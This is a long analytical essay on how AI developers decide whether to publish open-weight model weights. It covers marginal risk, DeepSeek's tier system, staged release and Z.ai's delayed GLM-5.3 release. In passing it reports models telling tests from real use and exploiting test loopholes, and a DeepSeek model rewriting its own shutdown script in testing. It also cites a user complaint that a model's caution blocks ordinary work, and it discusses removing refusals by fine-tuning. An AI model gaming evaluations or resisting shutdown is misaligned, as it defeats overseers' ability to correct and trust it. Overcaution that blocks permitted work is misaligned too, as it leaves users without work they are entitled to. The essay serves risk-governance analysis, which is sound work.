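A developer can also make a large step look small by dividing it into smaller ones. The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects that companies can take smaller steps without slowing down, and that the increases in risk add up across companies. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

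This is usually called the "boiling frog" problem, and companies that rely on marginal risk know about it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach high or critical danger without any single large jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk too. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a stable limit on tolerable risk a precondition for using marginal risk.

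Other industries have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, because nobody has enough experience to estimate how often a given ability leads to a catastrophe. A fixed limit on test scores is cruder than aviation's limit, but it would have stopped the third release in the example. Comparing every new model with those available in a fixed year, such as 2023, would at least show the accumulated rise.

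### When equals are already available

Developers who publish weights reply that if several models that score 50 are already on the internet, withholding another denies it to researchers and businesses but hardly inconveniences attackers, who can use the others. Thinking Machines makes this argument for Inkling, noting that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level. Its own figures support the claim, at least for general computer skills. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8%, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier.

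Closed developers use similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer in some way to competitors' models when they assess risk. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI also promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

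The argument depends on knowing that the other model is equal. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to measure even their own models, and that competitors' published scores may be incomplete or exaggerated. This is less of a problem with open models, because anyone with the hardware can test them directly.

A model that is no more capable than those already available can still add risk. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a popular new model may cause more of them. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths. And a model may be easier to run or adapt than others, which is why Thinking Machines also considered Inkling's accessibility and its handling of images and audio.

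The reply is stronger for developers who follow others than for those who lead. In the example above, each of the five models was 2 points ahead of everything available, so none of the developers could say that an equal already existed. Their releases then gave later developers equals to point to.

### Matching the tests to the model

A full worst-case test is expensive, so requiring one for every small model would make little sense. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the closed frontier in dangerous abilities. They recommend standard tests and shared safety guidance for models level with the frontier, and simplified tests for those well below it. The developer's description of a model's purpose shouldn't lower the requirements. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts a system intended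 for education in a higher tier if its abilities belong there.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also want tests that are proportionate and suited to open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, they set four criteria and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

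Matching tests to a model's danger is difficult because a developer needs to know how dangerous the model is before choosing the tests, and a quick test of the unmodified version may underestimate the danger. A reasonable compromise would be to remove the refusals from every model that might be near the frontier, which costs little, and to reserve specialist training for those that then score close to the best existing models.

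### Naming the attacker

Two developers can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they assume different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This makes it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

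Zhang's attacker profile has six parts: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Each has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism and cybersecurity. OpenAI specified its attacker's skill, data and budget fairly well but gave no time limit, which matters for an attacker who may need 367 attempts. Meta ruled out attackers with expertise in language models, which removed fine-tuning from the whole assessment.

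Tse and colleagues use a simpler division into four types:

- Ordinary users run a model as they find it and use published tricks to get around its refusals.
- Skilled developers can apply cheap fine-tuning methods on a single server.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of a developer.

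Publication gives all four groups the same file at the same time. A developer can't give it to the first group and withhold it from the last, so the test has to cover the strongest attacker likely to be interested. Weaker attackers still matter because there are many more of them.

### What a good result cannot rule out

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI's training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Meta gave its model 15 minutes per attempt and only basic tools, and acknowledges that better tools might have revealed more. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a few training examples and extra time to reason raised a model's performance well above the advertised level. Testers cannot try every combination of settings, and Casper and colleagues also note that the outcome of an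 attack can depend on details such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights.

OpenAI did not train gpt-oss on the biological texts it had filtered out earlier, so an attacker might have gained something by doing so. An indirect comparison suggests the gain would have been small. The closed model o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biological text, yet the two scored about the same on the biology tests once both had stopped refusing to answer.

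Tools also improve after the test. The weights stay the same, but next year someone may write a better program for dividing a long attack among several copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which programs of this kind outperformed simple ones like their own. Developers can repeat their tests with the new tools whether a model is hosted or published, but they can tighten the safeguards, if necessary, only on a hosted model.

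Some models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Fine-tuning probably reduces this problem because it rewards the model for succeeding at tasks it might otherwise avoid, but it is less likely to help with abilities the developer did not think to train.

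David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic similarly could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still monitor and restrict that model, but developers of open models can't do this. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that these developers treat a model as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than they would if they kept it on their own servers.

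## How developers decide whether to publish the weights

Test scores alone don't settle whether a developer should publish a model, because someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its rules for this decision, which for the first time named conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. By the next day the company had removed the file from its website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), though other people had saved copies. The rules described here are the 3 December version, which DeepSeek may still change.

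### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek makes separate decisions about hosting a model and publishing its weights. Approval for the website and API does not carry over to the download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. For both decisions, the company examines four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks: the model could help carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks: the model could make it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
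- Harmful manipulation: the model could persuade or deceive large populations or powerful decision-makers.
- Loss of control: people could no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for instance because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

In each field, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as the Beijing News reporter 赵 wrote in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026). The last answer can differ between a hosted model and a published one, because DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers. The company therefore switches those filters off and retests every model it plans to publish. When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

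Testing a model with its filters off leaves its trained refusals in place, so it falls short of the worst-case fine-tuning test that Tse and colleagues consider necessary before the weights are published. Fine-tuning can also change a model's tendencies, so a finding that a model could deceive people but rarely does is less reassuring once anyone can retrain it.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups, the strongest open-weight models and the leading models that people can use only through a controlled service. It does this separately in each field and ignores overall rankings. If s is the new model's ability in a field, o that of the strongest open-weight model and f that of the frontier, the tiers are:

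- L1: s < o
- L2: o ≤ s < f
- L3: s ≥ f

DeepSeek can put an L1 model online and release it for download after an ordinary safety assessment. For an L2 model, it must also do a red-line analysis, which examines how close the model comes to an outcome the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

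*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), by the technology reporter 程, lists three conditions that an L2 model must also meet. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that keep working after release. To publish the weights, it must complete the tests without filters and consider a staged release. Its ethics committee must give explicit approval.

At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company documents that margin internally. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* both describe this condition.

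### A model that leads only in hacking

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model with these scores on a 100-point scale. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the same open-weight model and the same hosted model lead in all four fields.

| Field | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 76 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |
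| Manipulation | 50 | 62 | 42 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 39 | 53 | 34 | L1 |
| Average | 51 | 65 | 50 | – |

The new model's average score is slightly lower than that of a model people can already download. A rule based on overall ability would allow its release, even though it is the best of the three at hacking.

To host the model, DeepSeek needs only the ordinary assessment in the three L1 fields. For hacking, it has to do the red-line analysis, but it can factor in its filters, monitoring and account bans. The L3 ban applies only to releasing the weights, so DeepSeek can launch the model on its website and API if those safeguards reduce the hacking risk enough.

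One L3 rating is enough to block the release of the weights. To publish them, DeepSeek has to repeat the tests without filters, find and document a safety margin for hacking, and get the committee's approval.

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). In the example, retraining that cut the hacking score to 70 would move the model to L2, and a score of 55 would move it to L1. Until then, customers could use the model through DeepSeek's API, but a bank that isn't allowed to send its data to DeepSeek would have to keep running an older model.

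### Zones that depend on society's defences

Tse and colleagues' framework starts from a different comparison. They ask whether the danger a release creates is more than society can absorb, and they consider four factors:

- The deployment environment covers where and how people use the model. After publication it ranges from hospitals to unregulated personal projects.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including attackers, careless operators and the model itself.
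- Enabling capability is what the model can do for an attacker. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced team could get out of them by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It depends, for example, on network security and on whether companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for.

With E, T, C and R for the four factors, the rule comes to this:

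a release crosses the threshold when exposure(E, T, C) > R

Publishing the same weights can therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. A model that finds software flaws does less harm if companies usually repair them within days than if repairs take months. Publication also increases E and T, because more people can use and modify the model in more places, so Tse and colleagues want a lower danger threshold for open weights.

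The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the hosting sites | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

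DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with other models, so they don't correspond to these zones. If no model were dangerously persuasive, the most persuasive one would be L3 in manipulation but could still be in the green zone. If the best open-weight model had already crossed a red line in hacking, a slightly weaker one could be L1 and still belong in the red zone.

The framework also leaves loss of control out of the risks it analyses for open weights, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publication makes this risk worse. Under DeepSeek's rules, however, loss of control is one of four risk areas that can block a release.

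### Choosing the most open option

At each step, Thinking Machines aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and to learn from each release before the next. It considers both the model and the readiness of the people who would have to defend against its misuse.

The company describes several steps between a private model and a public download. Selected defenders can use the model first to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it to build protective tools. The winners of a US government contest did this when they adapted a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers can examine the weights themselves. The general public can use a monitored service, which lets the company study misuse while it can still close accounts.

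Hosted fine-tuning is a step between ordinary API access and publishing the weights. Thinking Machines, which has a commercial interest because it sells such a service, Tinker, argues that this step captures most of the benefits of openness. Hosted fine-tuning gives attackers more opportunities than an ordinary API does, but the host can still monitor customers and cut them off.

Under Thinking Machines' rule, the developer of the hypothetical model would probably give defenders early access, then offer a monitored public service, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Thinking Machines warns that these steps can't be too slow, because what defenders learn from one model soon becomes outdated.

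Tse and colleagues include one more option, letting only approved users download the weights. This would suit a hospital that needs its own copy, but every approved user would hold the complete weights, and a single leak would have much the same effect as publication. Like Thinking Machines, they think developers more often choose between ways of releasing a model than between release and secrecy. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai gave to vetted security partners before publishing the weights.

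### Who judges, and what outsiders can check

| | DeepSeek | Tse and colleagues | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An internal committee, for weights at L2 and L3 | The developer, with an outside audit for models beyond the closed frontier | The company, after tests by outsiders |
| Fixed numerical limit | None | None | None |
| Standard of comparison | The best open and hosted models, plus red lines | Red lines and society's resilience | Existing open models and the readiness of defenders |
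| What outsiders see | A summary of results and reasons | Model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, if developers follow the advice | A summary of the tests |

The DeepSeek committee that approves publication has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who test models must be independent of those who manage releases, but the committee itself includes managers and product staff, who have reasons to want a release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will strictly follow safety rules they wrote for themselves when those rules conflict with commercial interests.

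DeepSeek promises a model card with every release. In it, the company has to confirm that it assessed the model, name the risks it covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain its decision. This is more than many developers publish. The most important document for an L3 model is the analysis of its safety margin, but according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing that in full. An outsider could read that a margin exists but be unable to check its size or how the company measured it.

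There are also few independent judges. Concordia AI helped write the red lines DeepSeek uses, wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, and carried out the assessment DeepSeek commissioned in November. DeepSeek's list of the benefits of openness matches the one in that framework almost word for word. Common standards make companies easier to compare, but an error in a standard would affect every company that relies on it.

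### A reference point that moves

DeepSeek's tiers change whenever another company releases a better model. Suppose DeepSeek withholds the invented model and leaves it untouched for seven months. Its hacking score stays at 76, but its tier does not stay the same:

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | New model | Tier in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 75 | 76 | L3 |
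| April | 66 | 85 | 76 | L2 |
| August | 78 | 92 | 76 | L1 |

The change in August is fairly easy to defend. By then anyone can download a model that is better at hacking, so publishing this one gives attackers little new. Even so, a series of such releases can greatly increase the danger, as the previous section showed.

The change in April is harder to justify. The new leader is available only through a service with filters and account bans, and no open-weight model scores close to 76. An attacker who can't get past those filters gains as much from the download in April as in January, except that the best open-weight score has risen six points. Yet DeepSeek no longer has to show the margin that L3 requires.

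With this rule, closed developers partly control when DeepSeek can publish. A big launch by OpenAI or Anthropic raises the frontier and can move DeepSeek's model down a tier. If closed developers slow down, more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January for safety reasons, so this could happen soon. DeepSeek's rule would then be stricter during a pause at the frontier than during a race, which is probably the opposite of what a cautious regulator would want.

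The tiers can also overlap. If the strongest open-weight model scored 80 in hacking and the best hosted model scored 75, a new model that scored 78 would be weaker than the strongest open model but stronger than the frontier. It would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3, and the committee would have to decide which applied.

A model can also move between tiers when the difference in scores is smaller than the measurement error. DeepSeek could put the hypothetical model in L2 or L3, depending on how it treats a one-point lead.

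DeepSeek has some protection against a drifting standard. Its evaluators record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and both the marginal and cumulative contribution of the release, according to 程. The company also promises not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever its tier. But L1 models don't need a red-line analysis, so DeepSeek can skip the most thorough check against a fixed standard once someone else has published a stronger model. The tiers are a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs, but they limit danger only if the red lines stay fixed and DeepSeek applies them to L1 models as well.

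### Judgement or fixed numbers

DeepSeek argues, as do Tse and colleagues, that a model's abilities only partly determine its risk. DeepSeek also considers the model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting it runs in. Tse and colleagues recommend judging their four factors together instead of testing each separately, because a change in one can offset or worsen another. A hacking score of 76 could be tolerable in a country whose hospitals are well protected but dangerous in a country whose hospitals run old software.

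Test scores are also uncertain. Thinking Machines calls safety testing an imperfect but essential substitute for measuring what a model can do in the real world. Tse and colleagues write that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models, because nobody knows how well the safeguards will survive further training. A limit of exactly 75 points would be more precise than the tests themselves, and developers could train a model to stay just below it.

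A fixed limit can also become too strict. Tse and colleagues expect that thresholds could rise over time if open-source communities find and repair weaknesses together. Thinking Machines likewise points out that a model too risky to publish today could become safe to publish once defences improve.

These are good reasons not to let one number decide everything, but if a company relies on judgement and never states how much hacking ability is too much, nobody can show that it broke its own rule. Societal resilience is especially easy to overestimate because there is no agreed way to measure it. Thinking Machines lists how to measure it as an unsolved problem, along with what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what should stop a release. It plans to publish more detailed criteria. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared, standardised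 thresholds urgently needed, but they propose no numbers.

A developer could combine a score threshold with human judgment. It could announce in advance that a certain score on a fixed set of hacking tasks, tested with refusals removed, will trigger an outside review. The reviewers would then weigh everything else, and people would still decide whether to publish the model. Outsiders could at least see whether the review took place.

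### The case against holding back

Supporters of open release argue that caution has its own dangers. Thinking Machines says that if only a few companies hold the strongest models, expertise in training and running AI may become concentrated in those companies, and everyone else will be less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. Tse and colleagues similarly expect open weights to increase competition, let developing regions study and adapt advanced AI, and give more people influence over how companies build and test it.

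DeepSeek's L3 rule prevents it from publishing a model that matches the closed frontier in a risky field unless it can document a margin, so closed companies keep their lead in that field among publicly available models. ChinaTechNews warns that users outside China may get DeepSeek's best models only through its API and have to run older or less risky ones locally. This mostly affects organisations that can't send their data abroad and those that fear losing access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did.

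Staged release doesn't fully answer the objection, because the developer chooses who counts as a trustworthy defender. A large security company is much more likely to be chosen than a small hospital in a poor country, though both need protection. Hosted fine-tuning also lets the host refuse or remove a customer.

Publishing the weights spreads power less widely than supporters sometimes suggest, because few users can afford the servers needed to run near-frontier models. Both the companies that argue for openness and the closed developers that warn against it have products to sell.

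Waiting a few months for the weights would do most users little harm, but waiting years would leave local users dependent on old models or on a handful of hosts. Thinking Machines wants its stages to move quickly but has set no time limits.

Advocates of caution point out that a developer that waits can still publish the weights later. But a company that spends three years as one of the few suppliers of a powerful technology may gain customers, expertise and political influence that it keeps even if it does publish them.

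## What happens when weights come later than hosted access

Developers that publish weights after a hosted launch have recently done so within days or weeks. Z.ai waited three days with GLM-5.2 and two weeks with GLM-5.3. It attributed the longer wait to safety, but other delays may have more to do with business or engineering.

### Fourteen days for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Subscribers to its coding plan, which costs $18 to $168 a month, could use the model that day, and API customers got access slightly later. The company held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards first.

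The model's hacking ability had grown faster than Z.ai expected. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai changed only the later rounds of training, using more tasks and more varied ones. Some of these tasks involved looking for vulnerabilities, so Z.ai had meant to improve that skill. But according to Z.ai's model card, the largest gains were in the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack.

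| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Develop attacks (869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Develop attacks (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

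All of these scores come from Z.ai. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. But the model card lists them under Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model.

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. Its 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 is about eleven of 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test once. The standard error of GLM-5.3's score is √(0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 1,507), or 0.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce such a lead. The 30-point rise on ExploitBench is much harder to dismiss. Z.ai's figures for two older models on that test, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, also agree with those UK AISI and CAISI published in July.

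Z.ai planned to widen access in steps. Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, then more people would get access through the API, and the weights would follow once the safety evaluations were complete. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai also described three protections: a filter for risky requests, monitoring of the model's reasoning as it works, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after publication.

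Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). The Italian firm noze gives 25 August in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), perhaps because Z.ai created the download page before opening it to the public.

### What Z.ai did in the meantime

Li Zixuan, a manager at Z.ai, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's hacking ability, the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reported. Z.ai has revealed very little else about those two weeks. The model card lists 16 benchmarks and describes the test conditions in detail, but none of the benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmful requests or what it does after someone fine-tunes it. The card also doesn't mention what the security partners found.

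The hacking scores on the card are the ones Z.ai announced at launch, and a note dates the figures for one coding test to 14 August, so Z.ai probably drew up the table before the review. The table would look the same whether or not any extra safety training had made the model worse at hacking.

In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, GrizzlyBear5678, who used the published model, complains that its caution sometimes makes work impossible. Z.ai may have strengthened the refusals before releasing the weights, but one complaint is weak evidence, and this user did not compare the downloaded model with the hosted version.

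Z.ai did not apply the same delay to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had launched Flash together with its weights. The company also confirmed that Flash was Ox Alpha, which people had been using on OpenRouter and other platforms without knowing who made it. Flash therefore had a period of hosted access too, but its users couldn't prepare to download the weights because nobody had announced their release.

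Flash has 321 billion parameters and the MIT licence, while the full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion and its own licence. By 2 September, Hugging Face counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but these counts suggest that the delayed full model was the less popular of the two. Holding back only the full model achieved little if Flash has most of its hacking ability; otherwise, Z.ai had a good reason to treat the two differently.

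### Which delays were about safety

| Model | Hosted launch | Weights | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | No earlier hosted launch | August 2025, after a postponement in July | Weeks of postponement | More safety testing |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 days | No known safety reason |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Planned for 27 July 2026 | 11 days, as planned | No known safety reason; computing capacity was short |
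| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days | Safety assessment and stronger safeguards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days | Unclear; Moonshot had reduced its hacking ability before launch |

When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, everyone had to wait, because there was no hosted version to use in the meantime. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company wanted more time for safety tests. By the time it released the model, it had published the results of its worst-case fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues still object that OpenAI judged the release by its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

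Willison (2026) gives the date of GLM-5.2's hosted launch in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. A three-day delay is hardly enough for a serious safety review, and Z.ai may have just needed the time to prepare the files. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, GLM-5.3 was the first case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights. If he is right, the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not publicly give safety as the reason for their delays.

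Three days after Kimi K3 launched, while the weights were still unpublished, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot was turning away. A longer delay would have protected Moonshot's position as the only supplier.

A delay for safety can also be good for business. For two weeks, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it from Z.ai. The company could use the income. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable", according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The safety reason may still be true, but Z.ai never said which test result would have led it to wait longer or keep the weights private. Without that information, outsiders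 can't tell a safety review from a period of exclusive sales.

Before the hosted launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model was still far more capable at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The reduction carries over to the downloadable weights, though it isn't known how easily further training could reverse it.

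### When outside assessments arrive

An assessment can influence a release only if it arrives before the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July, a month after the weights became public. AISI published its comparison of open and closed models the same day.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 helped develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison, though it appeared to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai might have wanted these findings before it published the weights, when it could still have given the model more training on biology questions.

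UK AISI and CAISI were much faster with Kimi K3, publishing a preliminary assessment on 23 July, a week after the hosted launch and four days before the planned release of the weights. The overall result was fairly reassuring because Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models. But in one of ten attempts it took over the whole of "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. The institutes concluded that, given initial access and instructions to attack, the model could break into small, weakly defended business networks on its own.

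Moonshot therefore had a warning from two governments before its planned release date, and then published the weights. This was defensible because four closed models already available to the public had completed the same network, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. But those models have filters on their hosts' servers, and a downloaded Kimi K3 does not.

A two-week interval is long enough for a preliminary assessment like this one but probably too short for a full one. If CAISI had started evaluating GLM-5.3 on launch day and again taken 22 days, it would have finished on 5 September, eight days after Z.ai published the weights. A developer can avoid this problem by giving testers access before the hosted launch, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

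### What evaluators can test before the download

Evaluators with hosted access can measure what a model does as its developer serves it, including how well its refusals and filters work together. Hosted tests of Kimi K3 were quite informative because the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network, so refusals probably hid little of its ability.

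The assessment was still narrow. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, whereas estimates for other models drew on many more tasks and more kinds of skill. One success in ten runs on the simulated network also gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%.

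Another difficulty is that testing a hosted model reveals the test questions to the host. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro without using the developers' own services, and it planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public.

Evaluators also need the weights, or a very permissive fine-tuning service, to run worst-case fine-tuning tests. Some research by AISI's Model Transparency team depends on having the weights.

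Public assessments haven't made full use of access to the weights. AISI acknowledges that it did not optimise its setup for the open models and so probably underestimated them slightly. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers tried again a few times until it complied, which they could have done through a website. For these results, having the weights mainly gave AISI more control over the test conditions.

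A developer can also give evaluators the weights before it gives them to the public. A government institute could then remove the model's refusals and run its confidential tests while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. Sharing them early risks a leak. Z.ai said only that its partners would work in "controlled settings", which could mean anything from a private copy of the weights to an ordinary account with fewer filters.

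### What users lose and gain

Until the weights are released, customers can't run the model privately, fine-tune it freely or choose between hosts. If the only supplier runs short of computers, as Moonshot did, new customers may not get access. A two-week wait is a small inconvenience for most organisations, since buying and setting up suitable servers can easily take longer.

Until the weights are released, users also have to rely on a promise. News reports described GLM-5.3 as open on the day of its launch, when the public couldn't download it and Z.ai hadn't announced a licence. Its predecessor had the MIT licence, so many people could reasonably have expected the same. According to noze, the actual licence is almost identical to MIT but adds one condition. Companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by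 Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

This clause won't affect most businesses, but it would immediately affect a large cloud company that had spent the two weeks preparing to offer GLM-5.3, as well as customers who had hoped to rent the model there.

Z.ai also published the notes on how it ran its benchmarks only when it released the weights. They show that it adjusted the "two hours" in ExploitGym for each model's typical speed, which it put at 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, instead of using clock time. In noze's reading, this gives the models equal numbers of tokens. But the note could also mean that each model gets as many tokens as it normally produces in two hours, up to 828,000 for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for Kimi K3. In that case, GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3, 105 tasks to 36, would be partly due to its speed.

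Z.ai could have published the licence and the notes at launch, because neither contains anything an attacker could use. Developers that delay weights for safety have no similar reason to delay such documents.

The model people try on the website may also differ from the one they later download. The developer may strengthen the model's refusals before releasing the weights, and filters or a different numerical precision can make the hosted version behave differently. Organisations that plan to switch to a local copy can save prompts and answers from the hosted version, then repeat the prompts on the download. This will show whether the earlier trial is still a good guide, though not what caused any difference.

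The interval also helps users. A month of Z.ai's cheapest coding plan costs about as much as an hour and a half on the cheapest rented machine that can hold GLM-5.3, so an organisation can test whether the model suits its work before paying for hardware. Developers of serving software get time to prepare too. When the weights came out, the model card listed several programs that could run them, including some for Huawei's Ascend chips. By 2 September, one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads.

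Defenders get some time to prepare before the weights are released. On launch day, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity. Z.ai also offered to scan selected projects and give their maintainers access to the model. The projects in the ledger averaged nine flaws each, which an active team might repair in two weeks. But many projects depend on a few volunteers, and a repair protects people only after they install it.

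The interval also gives critics a chance to object while the developer can still respond. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so Brockman had a commercial interest in the warning. Z.ai published the weights eleven days later.

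### Whether two weeks are enough to matter

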